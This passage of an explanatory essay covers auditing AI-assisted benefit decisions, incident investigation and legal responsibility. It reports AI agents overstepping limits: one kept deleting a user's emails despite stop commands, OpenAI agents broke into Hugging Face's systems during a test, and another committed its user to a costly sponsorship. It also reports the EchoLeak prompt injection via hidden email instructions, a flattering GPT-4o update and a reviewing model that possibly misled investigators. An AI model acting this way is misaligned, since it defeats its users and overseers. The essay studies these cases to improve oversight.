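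The students submitted 150 of the 160 drafts without edits. The flagging agent reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and in those the students recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. One student said of auditing with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". They weren't completely passive, since they counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. Some of the agreement may have been correct, but the study had no independent answers to compare it with. Even so, a person's signature on a report is weak evidence that she examined the findings.

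The order of work seems to matter. The suggested attacks gave students something to try, and 21 students ignored them entirely. The flags and drafts were finished judgements that only needed approval. An auditor of the benefits office could therefore let an AI choose which files to reread, but should work out each claimant's income before looking at the AI's answer.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI for online commerce. The practitioners wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair to see if the attack still worked. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents, including whether their attacks were up to date. One practitioner worried that generated attacks "converge upon averages". Her concern fits the study's set-up, in which the auditing agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions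 of Google's Gemini 2.5. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, *S* would be 1 at most.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able to:

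- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

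Article 14 thus affects caseworkers through the design of the model they use, but doesn't oblige them to catch any errors. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A caseworker may be able to define automation bias and still confirm the duplicate slip. A seeded test avoids part of the difficulty because it measures whether caseworkers rely too much on the model, whatever they know about the bias.

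Illinois has gone further in requiring audits, but of different organisations. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

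The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, such an audit would score 2 on *P*. The text sets no comparable standard for *S* or *E*.

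SB 315's audits will cover the developer's own staff and controls, not the caseworkers. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which the engrossed text defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An agency could buy a model from a developer whose audit found no problems and still give its caseworkers twelve minutes per file. Of the three instruments, only the framework by Gaube and colleagues directly addresses the caseworkers' time, skills and incentives, and its use is voluntary.

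### When an audit becomes surveillance

The methods that make these audits informative about people also make them intrusive. A caseworker could reasonably object that planted errors are traps, that screen records let a manager watch her all day, and that an inquiry into the model has become an inquiry into her. The audit still needs to cover caseworkers, because the office tells claimants that a person reviews their case, and somebody has to check whether the review does any good. But the agency can learn most of what it needs with much less monitoring.

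The audit can start by recording less, since the auditor doesn't need every click from every caseworker. A random 2% of files gives her about eight a day from the whole office, less than one per caseworker. She can delete the detailed records once she has finished the analysis.

She can also report results for the office rather than for individuals. This loses little information, because the individual results would be nearly meaningless. Fifty planted errors divided among ten caseworkers give each of them five. If one caseworker catches three, the 95% interval for her own catch rate runs from about 23% to 88%. Even if all ten are equally good and each catches 60% of errors in the long run, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them will catch no more than one of her five. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would therefore often be punishing bad luck. However, the groups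 reported on have to be large enough that individuals can't be identified. A figure for "part-time staff on the night shift" identifies someone if only one person fits the description.

Limits on disciplinary use are harder to design. If caseworkers expect punishment for each miss, they may warn one another about planted files, and the audit will no longer measure ordinary work. The agency can have an outside auditor keep the names and show each caseworker her own results privately. It can also agree in advance that managers may not use the results for discipline, pay or dismissal. An absolute ban would go too far, because the auditor might discover that someone had approved files for months without opening any of them, and claimants would continue to be harmed if the auditor said nothing. A narrow exception could cover deliberate misconduct, which the agency would handle in a separate case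 with its own evidence and a hearing for the caseworker.

Whether staff accept the audit may depend most on whom else it examines. If it records how long a caseworker spent on each file but not who set the quota, she is right to complain about surveillance. The report that gives the catch rate should also include the manager's targets, the provider's record of repairs and the time the agency allows for checking.

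## How an incident is investigated

An auditor can choose the week and the files, but an investigator starts after someone has been hurt, when some evidence may already be gone. Suppose the claimant with the duplicate May slip has now lost her home. The agency has to protect other claimants, find out what went wrong and decide whether the office may keep using the model. It should take the steps in roughly this order, because delaying one can make later ones impossible.

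| Step | Who does it | What delay can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | The office manager, with the provider | More wrongful refusals |
| Preserve the evidence | The agency's records staff and the provider | Logs, the faulty version of the model, fresh memories |
| Notify | The agency and the provider | Time for other offices to protect claimants, and for claimants to appeal |
| Rebuild the timeline | An investigator from outside the office | The chance to fill gaps in the logs by asking people |
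| Form rival explanations | The investigator, with caseworkers and engineers | Open minds, once everybody has settled on one story |
| Test them | The investigator, with a copy of the model | The old screen, rules and workload, which the office may since have changed |
| Recommend changes | The investigator | The attention of people who could make the changes |
| Decide whether the system may resume | The head of the agency or a regulator | Weeks of slower decisions for every claimant |

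### The first days

The manager could contain the harm by switching off the model, but then every claimant would wait longer. A narrower measure is to have a second caseworker calculate the income by hand whenever a refusal rests on more than one payslip. With an AI agent that acts by itself, somebody also has to know beforehand that the stop command works. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the process manually.

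Containment can also destroy evidence if the provider replaces the faulty version. The agency should therefore have the provider save a copy of the model and its settings before any repair, and export the logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If a claimant appeals after six weeks, the exchange that led to the refusal of her claim may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if somebody needs to investigate, and setting a longer initial period for riskier work such as financial decisions.

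Evidence about people can disappear even faster. The caseworker's memory of one file among forty fades within days, and she may remember it differently once she hears about the eviction. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need organisational records, such as those showing who approved a change, which safeguards existed on paper and who staff were supposed to go to with a problem. Without these, an investigator can reconstruct what happened on the screen and still not know why the office worked that way.

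The agency then has to notify the provider, the regulator (within the legal deadline) and other claimants whose refusals may be wrong. It should send the first notice before it has a complete explanation, even though the notice may need correcting. If twenty offices use the model and the fault causes two wrongful refusals a day in each, waiting fifteen working days would allow 600 more. The first notice only needs to warn that the model may count a slip twice and explain how to check.

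Insurers could give an agency a reason to investigate even when it would rather settle quietly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. It also proposes that they approve panels of technical specialists in advance, so that a policyholder doesn't spend the first days looking for somebody qualified.

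### Explaining what the AI did

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups, including system factors and contextual factors. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so they can cause a whole class of incidents. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes information between the model, the user and any tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job and include how the task was defined, which tools the agent had and what information it received. For example, a customer-service agent may give good advice when it can look up a customer's orders, but only generic advice when the order database limits its requests.

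Cognitive errors are failures in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and they come immediately before the harm. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. It could overlook existing code, fail to understand that a subscription means billing people repeatedly, decide to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or leave out error handling. They describe these errors as observable flaws in behaviour and do not assume that the agent has anything like a human mind.

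An investigator needs different records to check for system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System documentation and change logs help identify system factors. The user's prompts, outside information and details of the tools help identify contextual factors. The model's actions and its reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem, can help with all three, and they are the main evidence of cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues would include the exact model version and basic tool information in every incident report. They would let companies withhold more sensitive records, such as full prompts, until investigators ask for them.

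EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much investigators can learn without those records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues can tell from public information that the scaffolding did not filter out the email and that Copilot had access to it. They can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures would probably need different fixes.

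A reasoning trace may not reflect the process that produced the answer, so the investigator still has to check it with reruns. She also shouldn't rule out changes to a model as the cause just because each one looked good individually. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o overly flattering, OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each seemed beneficial might have combined to cause the problem.

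### Explaining what people did

The framework is designed for the agent and barely covers the person who approved its work. Ezell and colleagues drew partly on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the aviation industry uses to classify causes at four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An investigator at the benefits office could combine the two schemes.

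| Where to look | Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI: system factor | Nobody gave the model a check for duplicates | Change records; a rerun with one slip, then with two |
| AI: contextual factor | The upload page removed the dates from the slips | The original uploads; the page's version and error messages |
| AI: cognitive error | The model listed two slips for May and added them anyway | Its reasoning trace and output |
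| People: unsafe act | The caseworker confirmed the refusal without opening the slips | The screen record; her own account |
| People: precondition | The second slip was behind a tab, and she had twelve minutes | Her workload that day; the screen as it then was |
| People: supervision | The manager knew that caseworkers were skipping the slips and kept the quota | Targets, complaints, earlier spot checks |
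| People: organisation | The agency bought the model without testing it on duplicates | Purchase records and test plans |

Several of these explanations may be true at once. They conflict mainly over what the agency should change. One test is to give five other caseworkers the same file, screen and quota that the original caseworker had, without telling them how the case ended. If four of them also confirm the refusal, replacing the original caseworker would achieve very little.

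Huang objects to starting an inquiry into an AI agent by asking who gave it too much authority, as is usually done. People authorise a task, the software requests permission for single operations, and the harm arises from the operations' combined outcome. An investigator can tell from a log of forty-seven approvals that somebody approved forty-seven steps, but not whether she could have seen where they led. The researcher at Meta had told her agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but its memory system dropped the instruction. An investigator who looked only at her decision to grant access would miss that. Huang argues from a few reported cases, so the essay can't establish how often this explanation is right.

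Sorting causes by level has a weakness too, since it can miss problems in how the levels depend on one another. Human-factors methods, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's, also examine the conditions around an error. Investigators taking a systems approach in this spirit have to ask what each part relied on the others to do. The Uber crash of March 2018 is a good case to examine this way.

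### Tempe, layer by layer

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency. From the outside, the crash looked like the pedestrian's mistake. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at about ten at night, despite signs telling people to use a crosswalk. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly suggested impairment. In video from the car's front cameras, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

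If the video was right, even an alert driver could not have stopped. The distance a driver needs is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time to react and $a$ the braking rate. The car was doing about 65 feet per second (44 mph), and the police worked out that it could brake at 0.92 times gravity. Allowing 1.5 seconds to react, a driver needs 97 + 71 = 168 feet. Two seconds before impact, the car was about 130 feet away, so it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph unless the driver swerved.

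Investigators tested this explanation at the site. Four days after the crash, at the same hour and under the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that visibility had been considerably better than the video suggested. This test was generous, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But when the software first detected the pedestrian, the car was still about 350 feet from her, twice the stopping distance. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least to slow down. (The city later replaced the path on the central strip with rocks and added signs, so an investigator who came months afterwards would have found a different place.)

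The next layer was the software. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that the object will stay put or drive along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies it as a bicycle, again outside the car's path | Looking down |
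| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Operator's steering turns it off | Steers left |

Most of the confusion arose because the software was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, and it needed those positions to work out where the object was going. A woman walking steadily across the road could therefore appear repeatedly as a new object that wasn't moving. The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk.

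A second choice worsened the effects of the late recognition. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her when that second began, and the car traveled about 60 feet during it. After that, the software was designed to brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its limits, not merely to make an impact less severe.

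The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. With Volvo's braking on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo made the car and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the true number of avoided collisions may be lower.

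### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to Uber's tablet, which she used to note unusual events. This explanation mattered because it would have made the tablet's design part of the cause, but the records contradicted it. She had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes, and it had not displayed anything that needed a response. Video from inside the car showed her taking out a phone before the trip and placing it low in the centre console. Police obtained records from streaming services showing that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads.

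The NTSB also ruled out fatigue and drugs, but its evidence on drugs is weaker than its finding suggests. A police expert examined the operator at the scene and saw no grounds for a drug test. Uber's own rules required one after a crash, and her supervisor was there. The test could have been done for perhaps a day afterward, but nobody asked her to take it.

An inquiry that stopped here would have recommended hiring better operators. But the operator had finished a three-week training course, had driven the route 73 times under automation, and had received a performance award a few months earlier. The investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of her before the crash. Managers did occasional spot checks, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, in under a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, and with so few checks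 they probably missed others.

Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other recorded events. Uber said the tablet had made recording simpler, so one person could do both tasks, and the change let it put more cars on the road. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, invited but did not require them to submit safety reports.

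Under HFACS, watching the phone was the unsafe act, and the long, uneventful, solitary watch was its precondition. The rare spot checks fall under supervision, and the missing safety management falls under organisational influence. The systems question adds that several decisions, each made for a reason, together left one bored person as the last protection. Uber's engineers could hold back emergency braking because an operator was there to act. Turning off Volvo's system made the car rely on her even more, and removing the second person left nobody to notice that she had stopped watching.

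The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It then lists the contributing factors, starting with Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to address complacency, followed by the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB addressed none of its six recommendations to the operator. Two went to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. The recommendations are more useful for preventing another crash than the order of the causes.

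### Deciding whether it may run again

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor ordered a suspension a week later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, eleven months before the NTSB adopted its report. By then the company had gone through an internal and an external review. NTSB investigators had told Uber about safety problems as they found them, but the NTSB did not decide when testing could restart.

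The new arrangement differed at nearly every layer. The software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Two people sat in the car, and a camera sounded a chime if the one at the wheel looked away for several seconds. The cars drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph; the old limit had been 45.

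In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber had repaired that fault, but weak evidence about undiscovered faults, because the engineers knew exactly which case they had to pass. The low speed and short loop used when testing resumed were a better safeguard against undiscovered faults because they limited the damage such faults could do. A benefits office could resume similarly, starting with one type of claim, a second reader and planted errors, and adding other types only as the results came in.

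The NTSB can ask a regulator to respond to a recommendation by a deadline, but it can't make the regulator adopt the recommendation. In a December 2019 letter, it asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days (NTSB, 2019), and NHTSA replied on 6 March 2020, the 86th day (NHTSA, 2020).

### Why safety inquiries avoid blame

The NTSB does not assign fault. Its rules describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law forbids anyone to use its reports in a civil action for damages. This separation of investigation from blame is best established in aviation, which is part of the NTSB's remit. People are more likely to admit a mistake if the admission can't lead to a lawsuit against them, and investigators learn most from mistakes that people would otherwise hide. Investigators can also recommend a repair on evidence that would be too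 weak to convict anyone. Trout and colleagues want to apply the idea to AI through a voluntary, anonymised reporting database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

Such inquiries can shield culpable people, and can protect senior people better than junior ones. The pedestrian's family could not have used the NTSB's findings about Uber's oversight as evidence in a suit for damages. Terms like "safety culture" also obscure individual decisions. Some manager chose to remove the second person from the car, but the report attributes that choice to the company. The report doesn't name the operator either, but its statement of probable cause describes her conduct, and only she fits the description.

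The separation is defensible as long as someone else can still determine who was to blame. In Tempe, the police gathered evidence about the same crash, including the streaming records, which the NTSB then used. The law keeps the report out of a damages case but doesn't make the underlying events secret. The objection is much stronger where the safety inquiry is the only inquiry, or where a company can keep its records from everyone else by handing them to a confidential inquiry.

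A promise about one inquiry does not bind the others. The operator gave the NTSB an account that her phone records contradicted, while the police were also investigating the crash. An agency that investigates the eviction should expect its caseworker to be just as cautious. It can assign the safety interviews and any disciplinary case to different people, and before the caseworker speaks, it should tell her who will see her answers. Her part is then weighed against the manager's in the disciplinary case.

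### An inquiry by invitation

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face incident had no legal powers. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI let in two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI published its own findings the same day.

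The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. The first batch of transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, so it was a poor basis for judging how typical the behaviour was. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set. METR checked this set by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts that had produced them, and concluded that it covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of any large log could use the same check.

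To rebuild the timeline, METR had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts had only start and end times. It compared its estimates with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI had copied the messages on 20 July, a week after the period under study and after the breach of its own systems. METR thought significant changes to the messages were unlikely but could not rule them out.

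METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was sensible containment, but it meant nobody could test an explanation by repeating the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. Here METR had most of the transcripts and the interviews.

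There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It produced more than a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data in one early draft, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for audits, this part of the work would score at or near zero for substrate, however independent the three people were.

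OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR writes that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but admits that it had future cooperation in mind while drafting, since a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. The NTSB has less reason to worry about future cooperation because its mandate comes from Congress.

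The scope limited the inquiry more than any of this. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test they were taking. None covered who at OpenAI was supervising the test, what those people could see or when they noticed. The quality of the safeguards and of OpenAI's planned repairs was also out of scope. A Tempe report with the same limits would have explained the software in detail but left out the phone, the missing second operator and the spot checks. Nobody could have used it to decide whether the cars should go back on the road.

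## Dividing responsibility among those inside

A court can make the agency pay for a wrongful refusal without deciding which of the people involved was at fault. It has to divide responsibility when the agency sues the provider for part of the money, and a disciplinary body needs to know how far the caseworker was responsible before it punishes her. Both tasks are hard in Office B from the earlier example, where the model errs on 5% of files and caseworkers correct only 2% of those errors. At least four parties contributed to the uncorrected errors: the caseworker, the manager, the agency and the provider.

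### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Bovens's problem of many hands is partly about information, since an outsider can't tell who did what. It is also a moral problem, which remains even after a complete investigation. Each contribution at Office B looks ordinary. The provider only supplied recommendations, the agency bought a product that other offices use, the manager had a backlog to clear, and the caseworker followed the normal routine. If all these excuses succeed, nobody answers for a serious harm. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish responsibility spread within one organisation from responsibility spread along a supply chain. They add a newer form, in which AI agents start further agents, so the number of contributors keeps growing during the work.

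In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap, in which nobody is even partly at fault. He was concerned with machines that keep learning after their release. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes him as saying that the manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". If blame requires the ability to predict what the machine will do, neither deserves blame.

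Office B is a poor example of such a gap because its model is fixed and anyone could have found the fault by submitting a payslip twice. A provider that skipped this test may call the error unpredictable when it simply didn't check for it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that some organisations benefit from situations in which nobody is answerable and actively maintain them.

Some philosophers deny that genuine responsibility gaps would matter much. One version of this view, which *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) associates with Königs, is that existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. Tigard proposes looking ahead to who should correct the problem. This reply is strong for most purposes, because the claimant can get compensation under a no-fault rule, a regulator can withdraw permission, and engineers can repair the model. There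 may still be nobody to punish, which Danaher calls a retribution gap, but that is the right result if nobody did anything wrong.

The reply is weaker as a prediction of how people behave. People still want to blame someone even when no one deserves it, and they may blame whoever was closest.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a human operator with little control can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company that sells it. The caseworker at Office B is vulnerable to this because the refusal carries her name but doesn't mention the quota or the provider's test plan.

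Nguyen and colleagues describe a related condition, "nominal responsibility", in which someone is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. The caseworker has that authority in every file, but her quota leaves her too little time to use it. Investigators who read only her job description would conclude that she was in control.

The person nearest to a failure is not always a scapegoat. The operator in the Tempe crash had been watching her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. Whether someone is being blamed for her own failures or for other people's depends on facts about her situation, and there are some reasonable tests for it.

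### Four tests of a fair share

Causal contribution comes first because someone who did not contribute to the harm has no share of responsibility for it. The simplest test is whether the harm would have happened without the person's conduct, but this fails when two people each do enough to cause it. Suppose two supervisors sign a refusal that needs only one signature. Each can truthfully say that it would have gone out anyway. Tibebu and Shemtaga draw on the legal scholar Richard Wright's answer, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The file with either signature was sufficient, and the file alone was not, so both supervisors contributed.

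Evidence of the manager's responsibility will usually be statistical. Suppose that halving the quota in a seeded test raises Office B's catch rate from 2% to 40%. Caseworkers now miss 98 of every 100 model errors, and would miss 60 if they had more time. The quota therefore accounts for 38 of the 98 missed errors, although nobody can identify which 38.

Foreseeability depends on whether the manager could have expected errors of this kind to get through. It would be unreasonable to require the manager to have foreseen this claimant's duplicate May slip. Real power to intervene depends on a person's authority, information and time, and on what they stood to lose by intervening. The last test, who chose the arrangement, matters because people who set up a risky system for their own benefit have less excuse than people assigned to it.

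| | Contributed? | Could foresee such errors? | Could have stopped them? | Chose the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Yes, by confirming the refusal | Partly; nobody told her how often the model errs | In one file, yes; in forty a day, no | No |
| Manager | Yes, if a lower quota would have raised the catch rate | Yes, if the manager knew the model's error rate and saw one override in 1,000 files | Partly; lowering the quota may require more staff | Partly |
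| Deployer (the agency) | Yes, by using the model with this quota | Yes, by testing the office | Yes | Yes |
| Provider | Yes, by omitting a check for duplicates | Yes, by submitting a slip twice | In the model, yes; in the office, no | Only the model's part |

On these facts the agency deserves the largest share, because every answer in its row is an unqualified yes. The provider comes next. The manager's share depends on how much freedom the agency gave the manager over the quota, and would be much smaller if the manager had asked for more staff and been refused. The caseworker's share is small but perhaps not zero, since she could have reported that nobody had time to check the slips. Under the causal test alone, her share would be larger, because her click came last and was easy to identify.

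The ranking changes with the facts. If the caseworker had twenty files a day, both slips side by side on her screen and no extra paperwork for an override, most of her excuses would disappear. If the provider had warned the agency in writing about duplicates, much of the provider's responsibility would shift to the agency. The tests don't produce percentages, so a judge who wrote that the provider was 35% responsible would be estimating.

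### Joint and several liability

The claimant may not have to wait for that estimate, or suffer if it turns out badly. Under joint and several liability, defendants who are legally responsible for a single, indivisible harm each owe the claimant the whole amount. She can collect all of it from any one of them, but no more than her loss in total. The defendant who paid can then seek contributions from the others.

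Suppose the refusal cost her $10,000 and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the agency and 40% to the provider, which is bankrupt. If each owed only its own share, she would receive $6,000. If they are jointly and severally liable, the agency pays her the full $10,000 and has a $4,000 claim against the provider that it will probably never collect. Joint and several liability therefore moves the risk of a bankrupt defendant from the victim to the other defendants.

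That can be hard on a defendant with a small share. If the agency's share were 5%, it would still owe the claimant the full damages. The rule is easier to justify when the solvent defendant chose its partners, as the agency did when it bought the model, because it could have checked the provider's finances or demanded insurance. It would be very hard to justify applying the rule to a caseworker, who chose neither the provider nor the quota, though the claimant would usually sue the agency as the caseworker's employer.

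The rule covers payment only. Nobody would say that the agency deserves all the blame because it paid all the money.

### Two proposals for tracing fault

Contribution claims and disciplinary cases still require somebody to work out who did what. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that American tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) already has most of the necessary rules, because it has long dealt with people who act together. Courts lack a way to sort human-AI interactions so that they can tell which rule applies. Yao sorts them by who set the goal and who chose the means:

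| Interaction | Closest existing rule | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls every step | Defective products and inadequate warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The person sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, for means that the user neither controlled nor approved |
| The AI recommends and the person acts | Professionals who rely on a consultant | Depends on whether the person could check the advice |
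| The AI pursues a goal that nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes, known as a "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

Yao illustrates the second row with a *New York Times* report from March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. On Yao's analysis, Heyneman authorised the goal but not this means of reaching it. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to make payments, he would share the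 fault.

The benefits office belongs in the third row, with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The court found that they had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. Yao thinks a professional has a duty to question an AI's advice, but only as far as the system gives her the means. The developer may share the liability if the software presents invented cases as retrieved ones, but the fault is mainly the lawyer's if she files cases that the software labels as unverified. By the same reasoning, the provider of a model that displays only "refuse" bears more of the fault than the provider of one that displays "two slips found for May".

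The main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs, tool use and approvals. A court would look for the step where the work departed from what the person had authorised, so different steps in one incident can fall under different rules. Because the developer or deployer usually controls the log, Yao would let courts count missing records against that party. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers must build systems that require confirmation before high-risk actions, display uncertainty, regularly check that the AI is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs.

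The analogies are better at explaining why a user should escape liability than why a developer should bear it. A human contractor who does something wrong is personally liable, and so is an employee who acts outside the job for personal ends. An AI cannot bear liability, so Yao assigns it to the developer, which requires a separate argument about defective design. The framework also leaves out the manager's role at Office B. A log of the exchange between caseworker and model shows that she confirmed the refusal in forty seconds, but not that a manager had given her forty files. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court outcomes.

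Mukherjee and Chang start from the AI's design and observable behaviour. They worry that an AI's independence hides the human choices behind it. They imagine a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI creates more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. No one can sue the agents, the user made only a general request, and the developer says it sells a general-purpose tool.

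They propose a legal fiction called "operational agency", which treats three characteristics of the AI as evidence about the people who shaped it:

- what it was built to pursue, as evidence of human intent;
- what it could predict, as evidence of what people could foresee;
- its safety design, as evidence of how much care they took.

Rewarding a system for getting round copyright protection is direct evidence of the developers' intent. Telling a system to maximise users' engagement at all costs, with foreseeably harmful results, would point instead to recklessness or negligence. A developer could not claim that a risk was unforeseeable if the system's logs had recorded it, much as a drug company can't disown a side effect that its clinical data predicted. A graph connects these characteristics to developers, fine-tuners (who adapt a model by further training), deployers and users. Mukherjee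 and Chang call the fiction "permeable" because a court looks through the AI to people, whereas corporate personhood can prevent this.

At Office B, this could uncover a warning that a study of the caseworker's screen would miss. If the model's internal record contained "possible duplicate, 70%" and the provider had designed the screen to leave that out, this would be strong evidence against the provider and would help the caseworker.

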